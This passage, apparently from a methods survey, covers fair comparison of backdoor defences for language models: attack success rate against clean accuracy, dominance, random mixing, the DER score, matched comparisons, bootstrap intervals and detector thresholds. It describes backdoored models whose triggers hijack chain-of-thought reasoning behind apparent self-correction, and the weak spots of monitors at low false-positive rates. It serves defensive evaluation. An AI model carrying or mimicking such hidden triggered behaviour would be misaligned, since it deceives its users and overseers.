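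The table shows the rule applied to the main results of Fan and colleagues. ASR is averaged over 36 combinations of model, attack and task, and accuracy is measured on the GSM8K mathematics problems. HeadAlign fine-tunes attention heads that behave unlike the others, and Defensive Demonstrations puts examples of good behaviour before the prompt. X-GRAAD looks for likely trigger words and disturbs them, and FABE and LLMBD reword the prompt.

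| Defence | ASR | GSM8K accuracy | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| W2SDefense | 10.0% | 81.0% | none |
| BEEAR | 10.6% | 80.8% | W2SDefense |
| TIARA | 11.5% | 82.3% | none |
| CROW | 11.8% | 81.5% | TIARA |
| HeadAlign | 15.1% | 82.7% | none |
| Defensive Demonstrations | 18.7% | 83.4% | none |
| X-GRAAD | 20.8% | 81.3% | TIARA, CROW, HeadAlign, Defensive Demonstrations |
| LLMBD | 21.9% | 78.7% | all seven above |
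| FABE | 23.4% | 79.8% | all of the above except LLMBD |
| ONION | 56.6% | 81.6% | TIARA, HeadAlign, Defensive Demonstrations |
| No defence | 96.9% | 85.4% | none |

Six of the ten defences were each beaten on both measures by another defence. The remaining four, in order of rising ASR and rising accuracy, are W2SDefense, TIARA, HeadAlign and Defensive Demonstrations. Ranking by ASR alone would put W2SDefense first, even though it has the lowest accuracy of the four. The preprint's headline comparison also leaves out accuracy. Fan and colleagues report that TIARA's ASR is 7.2 points lower than that of Defensive Demonstrations, the strongest rival that doesn't change the model's weights, but Defensive Demonstrations scored 1.1 points higher on GSM8K.

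Some of these defences win by very small margins. TIARA beats CROW by 0.3 points of ASR and 0.8 points of accuracy, but the 95% confidence interval for TIARA's ASR runs from 9.9% to 13.2%. If each of the three models answered the 1,319 questions once, the standard error of an accuracy score is about 0.6 points. W2SDefense beats BEEAR by a similarly small margin. The gap between TIARA and Defensive Demonstrations is more certain, because Fan and colleagues compared them on the same prompts and got an interval of 5.4 to 9.1 points for the gap.

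The frontier also changes with the measure of utility. On open-ended prompts, Fan and colleagues score semantic consistency (similarity to a clean model's answers), where TIARA gets 88.1, W2SDefense 87.8, HeadAlign 87.7 and Defensive Demonstrations 87.6. On this measure, TIARA dominates HeadAlign and Defensive Demonstrations, leaving W2SDefense as its only competitor. The differences are small for such a coarse measure, but the operator of a general chatbot has no reason to prefer the GSM8K plot. In *Heads of Security*, one defence raised clean utility by 4.8 points on one set of agent tasks and lowered it by 15.4 on another.

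### Useless defences can be undominated

One defence dominates another only if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The undefended model stays on the frontier because it has the highest accuracy, even though the attack works 96.9% of the time. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules), tested two defences that reached 0% ASR by refusing every prompt, including harmless ones, so their utility was 0%. Even so, only another defence with 0% ASR could dominate them.

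In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang, Xu and colleagues tested their own defence, LMR, on image classifiers with nine ordinary backdoors. LMR averaged 95.03% accuracy and 0.53% ASR, and dominated six general-purpose rivals. It did not dominate EFRAP (95.51% accuracy, 89.41% ASR) or LACPDA (95.14% accuracy, 81.42% ASR), because both had slightly higher accuracy. Those two defences target backdoors that activate only when the model is compressed, and they did very little against ordinary ones. Yang and colleagues sensibly leave them out of the main comparison. Nobody would accept an ASR of 89% for half a point of accuracy, but that judgement requires weighing accuracy against ASR, which the definition of dominance doesn't do.

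### Mixing two defences at random

An operator can also run two defences and let a random number decide which one handles each request. If a share $p$ of requests goes to defence B and the rest to defence A, then

$$\text{ASR} = (1-p)\,\text{ASR}_A + p\,\text{ASR}_B$$

and accuracy follows the same formula. Changing $p$ moves the operating point along the straight line between the two. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, proved this for classifiers such as fraud detectors, using a weighted coin. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) uses the same argument for pairs of agents that differ in accuracy and cost.

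For example, a mix that sends 54% of requests to Defensive Demonstrations and 46% to W2SDefense has the same accuracy as TIARA, 82.3%. Its ASR is 14.7%, compared with 11.5% for TIARA. The best mixture of TIARA's rivals at this accuracy sends 76% of requests to HeadAlign and the rest to W2SDefense. Its ASR is 13.9%, which is 2.4 points higher than TIARA's.

No single defence dominates HeadAlign, but a mixture of two others does. Randomly sending 64% of requests to TIARA and the other 36% to Defensive Demonstrations matches HeadAlign's accuracy of 82.7% and has an ASR of 14.1%, compared with HeadAlign's 15.1%. The one-point gap could be noise, but it shows how a defence can be redundant even when no single alternative dominates it. The points that no mixture can beat are the corners of the convex hull, which here are W2SDefense, TIARA, Defensive Demonstrations and no defence.

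Hu, Bieker and colleagues (2024), in *RouterBench*, count a system that chooses between cheap and expensive language models as significant only if it beats the random mixture. The same standard suits a defence with a strength setting. If an operator switched TIARA off at random for 35% of requests, accuracy would be 83.4% and ASR about 42%. A milder setting of TIARA would have to beat that to be worth building, and Defensive Demonstrations already reaches an ASR of 18.7% at the same accuracy.

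The formula gives the success rate of a single attempt, which understates the risk if the attacker can retry. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt under the same defence, resending a failed prompt to TIARA achieves nothing. If the prompt is resent to a mixture, it will eventually reach the other defence, so the attack works on every prompt that gets past either one. For W2SDefense and Defensive Demonstrations, that is at least 18.7% of prompts, and about 27% if the two fail independently. Choosing the defence from a hash of the prompt's text would stop identical retries, but the attacker could change a word. If the trigger arrives in documents that unsuspecting users paste in, nobody is retrying, and the simple average is the right figure.

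Mixing two defences by coin flip reproduces both columns of the table exactly, since both are plain averages, but the result is also hard to apply to a real service. ASR covers mathematics, dialogue and harmful requests, while accuracy covers only mathematics, so the mixed point describes no particular stream of requests. The mismatch matters little for TIARA's ASR, which averages 11.6% on GSM8K, 11.8% on UltraChat and 11.2% on HH-RLHF. A rival's ASR could vary much more by task, in which case sending mathematics to one defence and dialogue to another might beat the coin flip.

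The mixture also requires the operator to host two copies of the model, because W2SDefense changes the weights and Defensive Demonstrations doesn't. An operator who can't retrain can't use W2SDefense or HeadAlign, which leaves TIARA and Defensive Demonstrations as the undominated defences.

### The defence effectiveness rating

Papers often avoid the plot by reducing each operating point to one number. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) introduced the defence effectiveness rating (DER) for this purpose. If $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is the drop in ASR after the defence and $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ the drop in clean accuracy, both as fractions, then

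$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{acc}}) + 1}{2}$$

A DER of 1 means that ASR fell from 100% to zero with no loss of accuracy. A DER of 0 means that accuracy fell from 100% to zero while the attack worked as well as before. Leaving the model alone gives a DER of 0.5, so 0.6 is a poor result.

*PBP* and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) give the same formula. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) swaps the two drops and moves the "+1" inside a bracket, so a perfect defence would score −1. This is surely a misprint, since the paper reports scores of up to 98.06%.

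DER gives both drops equal weight, so a one-point fall in ASR offsets a one-point fall in accuracy. That seems wrong in one case from the 2023 paper's table. Against a backdoor called Trojan in an image classifier, plain fine-tuning left 92.59% accuracy and 35.50% ASR, for a DER of 0.82. A method called ABL left 70.70% accuracy and 0.02% ASR, for a DER of 0.89. ABL scored higher even though the model lost 23 points of accuracy, roughly a quarter of the images it used to classify correctly. A defence that destroyed the model could even score higher than no defence, which has a DER of 0.5. If a defence took the undefended models of Fan and colleagues from 96.9% ASR and 85.4% accuracy to zero on both, its DER would be 0.56.

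The two $\max$ terms leave out any rise in accuracy or ASR after a defence. The 2023 paper justifies this by saying that such rises are rare. Yet its own defence, FT-SAM, raised accuracy in four of ten attacks in the main experiment, once by 6.7 points, and these gains did not count towards its DER. Averaging DER over attacks causes another problem, because a weak attack limits the score. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, one backdoor worked only 27.81% of the time before any defence, so no defence could score above 0.64. FT-SAM cut the ASR to 2.09% and scored 0.61, which looks poor beside the 0.98 it scored against a stronger attack.

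Researchers can also tune a defence to raise its DER. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* chose the threshold that gave its own detector the highest DER and called this a fair comparison with other methods. It took its results for 15 rivals from *BackdoorBench* (2024), a public collection of attacks and defences for image models. Unless somebody tuned those rivals for DER too, choosing the threshold this way favours the new detector. At the lowest poisoning rate, the new detector scored 0.63 and the best rival 0.59, a gap small enough for tuning to matter. Finding the best threshold also requires triggered inputs, which an operator who doesn't know the trigger won't have.

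### Other single-number scores

Some papers use a ratio. *CapLite* (2026), on prompt injection, divides the percentage of tasks completed under attack by the thousands of tokens used. CapLite scores 1.69 and its nearest rival 1.24, although three rivals completed between 5.9 and 11.6 percentage points more of the tasks. The ratio does not count successful attacks. Those three rivals let through 214, 435 and 676, while CapLite let through none. An agent that completed 10% of its tasks using 5,000 tokens per task would score 2.0, higher than all of them.

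*Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) instead picks the defence closest to an ideal point with 0% ASR and no utility loss. Distance on a plot depends on the scale of each axis, so stretching the accuracy axis can change which defence is closest.

A third approach uses the hypervolume, an area measure from multi-objective optimisation. For a single operating point, it is the area of the rectangle between that point and a chosen bad corner. For several settings, it is the total area their rectangles cover. The next table gives all of these scores for the four undominated defences. The ratio is points of ASR removed per point of accuracy lost, the distance is to the ideal point (0%, 85.4%), and the bad corners have an ASR of 100% and an accuracy of either 0% or 80%.

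| Defence | DER | Ratio | Distance (lower is better) | Area, corner at 0% accuracy | Area, corner at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W2SDefense | 0.9125 | 19.8 | 10.9 | 7,290 | 90 |
| TIARA | 0.9115 | 27.5 | 11.9 | 7,284 | 204 |
| HeadAlign | 0.8955 | 30.3 | 15.3 | 7,021 | 229 |
| Defensive Demonstrations | 0.8810 | 39.1 | 18.8 | 6,780 | 276 |

DER, distance and the area from 0% accuracy all rank W2SDefense first and Defensive Demonstrations last. The ratio and the area from 80% accuracy give the reverse order. Moving the area's corner from 0% to 80% accuracy changes the ranking because it changes how much each accuracy point counts. An operator who regards 80% as the minimum acceptable accuracy will value the step from 81% to 83% much more than someone who measures from zero.

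Other area scores use the whole curve. Hu and colleagues average the height of the convex hull over a range that all the systems share, which for backdoors would be the average ASR along the hull. Between 81.0% and 83.4% accuracy, adding TIARA to the other defences lowers this average from 13.8% to 12.7%. If the range extends to the undefended accuracy of 85.4%, TIARA lowers the average only from 33.8% to 33.2%, and its contribution looks negligible. This is because nearly half of the longer range lies between Defensive Demonstrations and no defence, where the ASR averages 58% with or without TIARA.

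Curves seldom cover the same range, so comparing them requires filling in the missing parts. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) extends each system's best quality flat to the highest cost in the comparison, and joins the low end to the worst point that any system reached. That is reasonable for routing, where a system can always spend more money for the same quality. But if researchers tested a backdoor defence only at strict settings, a made-up end point could decide the ranking.

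All these scores are limited by what the two axes measure. *BackdoorBench* adds robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the defended model answers correctly, and Yang and colleagues report a similar figure. With a third measure, the area becomes a volume, which *Multiobjective Optimization of Classifiers* (2014) uses to score sets of classifiers. The choice of corner or range then affects the score along all three axes.

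### When is a fixed exchange rate defensible?

Provost and Fawcett worked out what an exchange rate should be when the costs are known, and their reasoning carries over to backdoors. Let $q$ be the share of requests that contain the trigger, $C_a$ the cost of a successful attack and $C_e$ the cost of a wrong answer to an ordinary request. The expected cost per request is

$$q \cdot \text{ASR} \cdot C_a + (1-q)(1-\text{accuracy}) \cdot C_e$$

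A point of accuracy is therefore worth $w = \frac{(1-q)\,C_e}{q\,C_a}$ points of ASR. DER fixes $w$ at 1. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, that weight is correct only when a successful attack costs about 10,000 times as much as a wrong answer, which is about $1,000 if a wrong answer wastes ten cents of somebody's time.

At other values of $w$, a different corner of the convex hull is the cheapest choice:

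| One accuracy point is worth | Cheapest choice | Cost of an attack relative to a wrong answer, if one request in 10,000 has the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| less than 1.15 ASR points | W2SDefense | more than 8,700 times |
| 1.15 to 6.5 | TIARA | 1,500 to 8,700 times |
| 6.5 to 39 | Defensive Demonstrations | 260 to 1,500 times |
| more than 39 | no defence | less than 260 times |

W2SDefense narrowly beats TIARA on DER because DER weights accuracy and ASR equally, and TIARA pulls ahead only when accuracy has more than 1.15 times the weight of ASR. If accuracy counted double, TIARA would win. These boundaries are uncertain. If TIARA's true ASR were 13.2%, the top of its confidence interval, it would be the best choice only when accuracy had between about 2.5 and 5 times the weight of ASR. If it were 9.9%, the bottom of the interval, TIARA would dominate W2SDefense.

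An operator with one service and rough estimates of these quantities can reasonably set an exchange rate, and should do so before seeing the results. The estimates needn't be exact. In one of Provost and Fawcett's examples, a false alarm costs $10 to $20 and a missed case $200 to $250, and the same classifier is best over the whole range. The hardest quantity to estimate for a backdoor is $q$, because most operators don't know whether their model has one. If only one model in a hundred does, $q$ falls a hundredfold on average, and an attack has to be about 26,000 times as harmful as a wrong answer before any of these defences is worth using. An attacker can also use the trigger much more often than the operator assumed.

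A constant rate also assumes that reducing ASR from 50% to 49% is worth as much as reducing it from 1% to 0%. That is fair when each successful attack does separate, limited damage, but not when the attacker can keep trying and needs only one success, for example if the backdoor leaks a password.

Researchers who compare defences for unspecified users don't know how those users would trade accuracy against ASR, so any exchange rate they choose is arbitrary. Sometimes the choice of rate makes little difference. In the main experiment of the paper that introduced DER, fine-pruning averaged 0.04 points more accuracy than FT-SAM and 19 points more ASR. Neither dominates the other, but fine-pruning would be the better choice only if a point of accuracy were worth more than 480 points of ASR. TIARA and W2SDefense differ by 1.3 points of accuracy and 1.5 points of ASR, so which is better depends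 on the rate.

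## How are defences compared at the same clean accuracy?

Most papers report each defence at one setting, and these settings rarely give the models the same clean accuracy. A defence can then look secure because its setting damages the model more, or harmless because its setting is too weak to do much. Researchers can avoid this by tuning the defences to match on one measure and comparing them on the other. A utility-matched comparison holds clean accuracy equal and ranks defences by attack success rate (ASR), where lower is better, while a security-matched comparison holds ASR equal and ranks them by clean accuracy.

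Suppose that two made-up defences, each run at four strengths on a model with 85% clean accuracy, give these results:

| Clean accuracy | ASR, defence A | ASR, defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 60% | 45% |
| 82% | 25% | 18% |
| 80% | 9% | 12% |
| 77% | 4% | 10% |

A paper that ran A at its strictest setting and B at its mildest would report ASRs of 4% for A and 45% for B, while a paper that did the opposite would report 60% and 10%. At equal clean accuracy, B has the lower ASR at 84% and 82%, and A has the lower ASR at 80% and 77%, so the choice depends on how much accuracy the operator can give up. A security-matched comparison uses the same data to compare accuracy at a fixed ASR. At an ASR of 10%, A keeps an accuracy of about 80.1% (interpolating between its two nearest settings) and B keeps 77%.

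The first version of the preprint by Fan and colleagues compares defences without matching them. They tested TIGS, which flattens only suspicious attention rows, against global smoothing, which flattens all of them, and found that global smoothing lowered ASR but lost an unacceptable amount of utility. That result counts against only the smoothing setting they used, and a gentler one might have kept most of the accuracy and still stopped the attack. In the revised version, they matched TIARA and uniform temperature scaling before comparing them.

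Two defences can also have the same accuracy by chance. In the first version's results for Llama-3-8B with the BadChain backdoor, TIGS and LLMBD both scored 80.5% on the GSM8K mathematics problems, with ASRs of 10.5% and 22.2% respectively. TIGS may be the better defence at this accuracy, but the comparison covers only one setting of LLMBD, and another setting with the same accuracy might stop more attacks. LLMBD scored only about 74% on the same questions when the model carried any of the other three backdoors.

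### The procedure

A matched comparison takes eight steps.

1. Fix the model, the attack, the prompts and the decoding. Every defence has to face the same backdoored checkpoint, the same clean and triggered prompts and the same rule for counting a successful attack. Decoding is the method that turns the model's probabilities into text, for instance by always taking the likeliest token or by picking at random among likely ones.
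2. Choose a range of settings for each defence, from one so weak that the model behaves almost as if it had no defence to one so strong that accuracy clearly suffers. For TIARA the main setting is the maximum strength of the flattening, for a screen it is the threshold, and for a repair it might be the learning rate.
3. Run every setting on validation data, meaning prompts that serve only for choosing settings.
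4. State a target for clean accuracy and pick a setting that meets it.
5. Freeze that setting.
6. Measure ASR and clean accuracy on held-out prompts, which played no part in the choice.
7. Repeat at several target accuracies, because the curves may cross, as they do in the table above.
8. Repeat with ASR held equal. Pick the mildest setting that reaches a stated ASR on the validation data, then compare clean accuracy on the held-out prompts.

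The clean-accuracy target works best as a maximum allowed drop from the undefended model's accuracy. In the first version of the preprint, the undefended Llama-3-8B scored 82.5% on GSM8K with BadEdit, an attack that edits the weights directly, and 81.8% with BadChain. A fixed target of 80% would allow a defence to lose 2.5 points against BadEdit and 1.8 against BadChain.

Step 4 is easy if the defence has a single strength setting, because the researcher can take the strongest value that still meets the target. TIGS has several settings, including the maximum strength, β, and the number of highly concentrated rows that count towards a head's suspicion score, k. Many combinations may give the same clean accuracy with different ASRs. A researcher who has triggered validation prompts can pick the combination with the lowest ASR, which shows how good the defence can be. An operator who doesn't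 know the trigger has to use a rule based on clean data alone, such as taking the strongest combination, and will usually get a higher ASR. A paper should say which rule it followed. Security matching always needs triggered prompts, so an operator without them can learn from the comparison but can't use it to tune a defence.

Step 6 matters because a setting can meet the target by luck. With 200 clean validation questions, a setting whose true accuracy is 78% will score 80% or more about one time in four. A researcher who takes the strongest setting that passes is likely to choose one that passed by luck, and its held-out accuracy will then tend to fall below the target. Readers therefore need to see the held-out accuracy as well as the validation score.

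### When no setting reaches the target

Some defences can't reach the target clean accuracy at any setting. LLMBD averaged 78.7% on GSM8K in the revised preprint, compared with 85.4% for the undefended models. Suppose the target is 82% and no setting of LLMBD reaches it. The operator could send a random 49% of requests to the undefended model, which would raise accuracy to 82% but also raise the ASR from 21.9% to about 59%. The comparison is fair, but most of that ASR comes from the undefended requests.

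It is clearer to report that LLMBD does not reach 82% clean accuracy, and to give its highest accuracy and the ASR at that accuracy. Omitting LLMBD without comment would hide this weakness, and giving it a lower target than the other defences would make the comparison unmatched again. Lowering the target for every defence may move the comparison to an accuracy that no operator would accept.

The same problem arises when defences are compared at a fixed ASR. ONION left an average ASR of 56.6%, so if stricter thresholds don't lower it to 15%, ONION can't be compared with other defences at that level. The useful figures are then the lowest ASR it reached and its clean accuracy at that point.

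Other defences can only be adjusted in steps that may skip the target clean accuracy. Defensive Demonstrations can only add whole examples, so if two examples give 83% and three give 81%, no setting gives 82%. Randomly mixing the two settings gives exactly 82%. If the researcher doesn't want to mix, the next best choice is the setting with accuracy just above the target, with the same rule used for every defence.

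### How exact can a match be?

On GSM8K's 1,319 questions, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.2 points. Each question is worth 0.08 points, so two defences that match to within 0.1 points differ by at most one correct answer. If their scores were independent, their true accuracies could still be 3 points apart.

The scores aren't independent, because both defences answer the same questions and most questions are either easy or hard for both. A paired comparison uses this. If $b$ is the number of questions that only the first defence gets right, $c$ the number that only the second gets right, and $n$ the number of questions, then the difference in accuracy and its standard error are

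$$\hat{d} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose $b$ is 60 and $c$ is 47. The first defence is then 1.0 point ahead with a standard error of 0.8, and the 95% interval runs from 0.6 points behind to 2.5 points ahead. Pairing has roughly halved the uncertainty, but the result still doesn't show whether the defences are equally accurate. Confirming a match to within 0.1 points would take about 300,000 questions at this level of disagreement. A tolerance of 0.1 points is therefore fine as a rule for choosing settings, but it doesn't establish that two defences reduce clean accuracy equally.

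Small mismatches in clean accuracy matter because ASR can change steeply with accuracy. TIARA and Defensive Demonstrations differ by 1.1 points of accuracy and 7.2 points of ASR. If a single defence's ASR changed with accuracy at that rate, a hidden mismatch of 1.5 points could make two equally good defences differ by almost 10 points of ASR. An advantage that appears at several target accuracies is harder to explain by such a mismatch.

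When a result averages over many models, attacks and tasks, researchers often use a paired bootstrap instead of the formula. They draw 1,319 questions at random from the test set, with replacement, so some questions repeat and others are left out. For each question drawn, they use the results of both defences. They compute the difference between the defences on this sample, repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. The same method works for ASR, with triggered prompts in place of clean questions.

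In the revised preprint, Fan and colleagues used a nested paired bootstrap with 10,000 repetitions. A nested bootstrap resamples at more than one level, for example first whole combinations of model, attack and task, and then the prompts within each. Resampling only the prompts would give an interval for those particular combinations, which would be a poor guide to results on other attacks.

The "±" that many papers print after a score shows its spread over random seeds, which leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. In the first version, TIGS scored 80.1% ± 0.2 on GSM8K under BadEdit, over five seeds. The 0.2 is how much the score varies between runs on the same questions. With a fresh sample of 1,319 questions, the score would typically move by about a percentage point.

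A confidence interval can also leave out the uncertainty from matching defences on clean accuracy. If a researcher picks a defence's setting once and resamples only the test results, the interval applies only to that setting. Someone who plans to tune the defence on their own data needs a wider interval, which the bootstrap can provide if each repetition resamples the validation data and picks the setting again.

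### Equal on which measure?

Models that match on one measure of clean utility may differ on another. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared 12 methods of unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. Some of these methods, such as NPO (negative preference optimisation), kept about as much accuracy on multiple-choice questions as methods that disturb the model's internal representations, but much less on open-ended questions.

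The first version of the preprint by Fan and colleagues has a milder example. Under BadEdit, Defensive Demonstrations scored 1.4 points higher than TIGS on GSM8K and 1.8 points lower on UltraChat, which measures similarity to a clean model's answers. If a researcher relaxed TIGS until it matched Defensive Demonstrations on GSM8K, its lead on UltraChat would probably grow. The GSM8K gap is larger than either defence's spread over seeds (0.9 and 0.2 points). The UltraChat gap is less certain because it is about equal to the larger spread there (1.9 points). Even so, the operator of a general chatbot shouldn't rely on a match in arithmetic. A stricter procedure requires each defence to stay within the permitted loss on every clean measure, while a simpler one matches defences on a single measure and reports the others beside it.

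### Equal attacks, tuning, data and time

Comparing two defences at the same clean accuracy is still unfair if one faced an easier attack or had more help. The most basic mistake is to copy a rival defence's attack success rate (ASR) from its own paper, because the same attack can succeed at very different rates in different tests. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, re-implemented four published backdoors for models that reason about images. Without any defence, one of these succeeded on 75% of triggered items from one benchmark but only 30.5% from another.

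Designers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Gradient ascent, for example, is an unlearning method that trains a model to make unwanted text less likely, and earlier papers often dismissed it and its variants as ineffective. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) found that two of the variants performed well, sometimes better than newer methods, with a well-chosen weight on preserving other knowledge. A fair comparison of backdoor defences would give each one the same number of settings to try, or at least the same computing time for the search.

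Researchers can unintentionally use knowledge of the attack when they tune a defence. In the first version of their preprint, Fan and colleagues varied the two main settings of TIGS, reported the effect on ASR and accuracy, and described k = 5 and β = 8 as a stable choice. If they chose these defaults from that experiment, they tuned TIGS with attack results that an operator wouldn't have. In the revised version, they tuned TIARA only on clean examples, split into groups of 300 and 200, and then froze the settings, which is better practice. Researchers who still want to tune with triggered prompts can use some attacks for tuning and others for testing.

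Defences need very different amounts of clean data. In the revised preprint, the three repairs below ran once for each of the 36 combinations of model, attack and task, while TIARA needed tuning only once for each of the three models.

| Defence | Clean examples per run | Runs | Total | Delay added to each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROW | 100 | 36 | 3,600 | none |
| BEEAR | 1,000 | 36 | 36,000 | none |
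| W2SDefense | 10,000 | 36 | 360,000 | none |
| TIARA | 500 | 3 | 1,500 | 12.9% |

TIARA uses the fewest examples in total, but that total reflects a research project with dozens of backdoored models, while an operator has one suspect model. To treat one model, TIARA needs 500 examples and CROW needs 100, or 300 if the operator repeats the repair for three kinds of task. TIARA therefore needs clearly less data than W2SDefense and BEEAR, but more than CROW. A comparison can give every defence the same number of examples, although some may not work at all with 100. It can also show each defence at several data budgets, which is fairer but takes more work.

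Delay differs just as much, from 12.9% for TIARA to more than 400% for LLMBD. A method that takes five times as long should be compared with methods given the same time, for example to answer several times and vote. Delay can also vary between settings of a single defence. In the first version, applying TIGS to the whole answer, and not only while the model reads the prompt, lowered ASR from 10.5% to 9.8% and accuracy from 80.5% to 79.6%, but raised the delay from 12.9% to 42.6%. A comparison that matched only accuracy might use either setting without showing that one is much slower.

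Repairs take computing time once, while inference-time defences take it for every answer. Fan and colleagues measured about 4.2 hours for W2SDefense on one A100 graphics processor. On a server that runs all day, an inference-time defence with a 12.9% delay uses the same 4.2 hours after about 33 hours of work. After that, the repair takes less computing time in total, leaving aside the 10,000 clean examples it needs.

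Comparisons should also count the hardware each defence needs. Zhang and colleagues compared their detector with a monitor based on a second, larger model that reads both the image and the reasoning. The monitor added only 0.14 seconds to a 4.91-second answer, compared with 0.81 seconds for the detector, but it needed four extra graphics processors and the detector needed none.

### Defences that refuse

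Fan and colleagues leave pure detectors out of their tables because a detector flags or rejects an input and returns no repaired answer. But many operators will have to choose between refusing and repairing. Researchers can plot both kinds of defence together by counting each refused clean question as a wrong answer.

The undefended model from the earlier screening example has 82% accuracy and an ASR of 100%. If a defence may lower accuracy by two points, a screen that refuses every input it flags can flag 2.4% of clean inputs, because 2.4% of 82 is about two points. If its scores on clean and triggered inputs follow normal distributions with means three standard deviations apart, it catches 85% of attacks at that threshold, so the ASR falls to 15%. If the means are 1.8 standard deviations apart, the ASR falls only to 57%. These ASRs can be compared directly with that of a repairing defence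 that also loses two points of accuracy.

When a defence refuses a question that the model would have answered wrongly, accuracy doesn't fall, but the user still gets no answer. A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something went wrong, while a wrong answer may mislead them. Comparisons should therefore report the share of clean inputs that each defence refuses alongside its accuracy.

When the contest is between detectors, researchers match them on the false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs that a detector flags. Detector scores have no common scale, so there is no other obvious way to give two of them equally strict thresholds. The work by Zhang and colleagues shows how to do this and where it gets difficult. In the backdoors they study, a trigger in the image makes the model change its answer partway through its reasoning, in words that look like ordinary self-correction.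 Their detector, INERTIAGUARD, adds up the model's uncertainty over each stretch of reasoning, $H$, and measures how far the model's preferred answer moved over that stretch, $B$. It then computes

$$\text{belief inertia} = H - B$$

In honest reasoning, the conclusion tends to change in passages where the next word is uncertain, so $H$ is large. In a hijacked chain, the conclusion changes a lot over text that is almost predetermined. The detector finds the lowest value among the stretches that depend on the image and flags the answer if that value is too low.

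Zhang and colleagues prove that under idealised assumptions the value can't fall below zero, which suggests zero as the threshold. Real models don't satisfy the assumptions exactly, so they set the threshold from data. They run the detector on 50 clean answers from the same model and task, and choose the threshold that flags 5% of them. They do the same for 11 rival detectors.

INERTIAGUARD's advantage over a monitor that reads the image and reasoning looks larger at a low false-positive rate than across all rates. AUROC, a popular summary across all rates, is the probability that a random triggered input looks more suspicious than a random clean one. On a benchmark of visual mathematics problems, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.91 and INERTIAGUARD had 0.98. At a 5% false-positive rate, the monitor caught 27% of hijacked answers and INERTIAGUARD caught 91%. An operator who can't refuse many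 customers needs the figures at the low false-positive rate.

The threshold has to be refitted whenever the conditions change. Zhang and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word and is unrelated to flattening attention. More random text is more uncertain, so a threshold fitted at one temperature would flag a different share of clean answers at another. They therefore refitted the threshold on 50 new clean answers at each of five temperatures between 0.3 and 1.2, and the false-positive rate stayed near 5%. At 1.2, the detector caught clearly fewer hijacks on the mathematics benchmark. Since the threshold had been refitted, this must be mostly because the detector separated hijacked answers from clean ones less well.

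Fifty clean answers are too few to set a 5% false-positive threshold precisely. If the threshold is the third-highest of 50 clean scores, the true false-positive rate lies between about 1.7% and 12% nine times in ten. Across that range, a detector whose clean and attack scores are three standard deviations apart would catch between 81% and 97% of attacks. Two copies of the same detector could therefore appear 16 points apart only because they were calibrated on different samples. With 1,000 clean answers, the range for the false-positive rate narrows to roughly 4% to 6%.

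Zhang and colleagues include the uncertainty from calibrating the thresholds in their confidence intervals. They resample the test items 2,000 times, keeping the clean and triggered versions of each item together, and recalibrate the thresholds each time. For one attack, INERTIAGUARD caught 99.2% of hijacks, with a 95% interval from 69.7% to 100%. Holding the threshold fixed would probably have given a much narrower interval, which would mislead anyone who has to calibrate the detector themselves.

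Some detectors have no threshold that flags 5% of clean answers. One detector in the comparison was a language model that rated how suspicious each chain of reasoning was from 0 to 100, and it gave 8% to 16% of clean answers a score of 90 or more. So many scores were tied that any threshold would flag too many clean answers or too few. Zhang and colleagues broke the ties by adding small random numbers to the scores, which is equivalent to choosing randomly between two thresholds.

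A researcher can instead control the false acceptance rate, the rate at which poisoned inputs get through. In *SAFER*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a screen that does this. They argue that most existing screens offer no explicit control over this rate, although even rare failures can be catastrophic in some uses. SAFER uses the distribution of available data to estimate how likely an input is to be clean, and accepts or rejects it on that basis. It needs no examples of poisoned inputs. The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds more closely as the amount of data grows, so it is weaker for an operator with 50 prompts. Hu, Zhang and colleagues report reliable control and better detection than existing screens on three benchmark datasets.

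For a screen, a security-matched comparison means fixing the false acceptance rate and comparing false positives, and a utility-matched one means fixing false positives and comparing the share of attacks caught. An accepted attack doesn't always succeed, since some triggered inputs get through without activating the backdoor. Researchers also need to state whether the false acceptance rate is a share of triggered inputs or of accepted inputs. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger and a screen accepts 9% of those, about one accepted request in 110,000 is poisoned. A target of 1% false acceptance is demanding as a share of triggered inputs, but in this example a screen that accepts everything would meet it as a share of accepted inputs.

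### Can the calibration method from unlearning be used for backdoors?

Wang, Han and colleagues faced the same trade-off in unlearning. Methods that remove more of the unwanted knowledge usually damage the rest, and two methods often have neither the better removal nor the better retention on both counts. They match the methods after training, by mixing weights. If $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ stands for the model's weights before unlearning and $\theta$ for the weights afterwards, the mixed model has the weights

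$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,\theta$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For each method, they look for the largest $\alpha$ at which the model keeps a stated share of its original score on knowledge it is supposed to retain. Then they compare how much unwanted knowledge is left.

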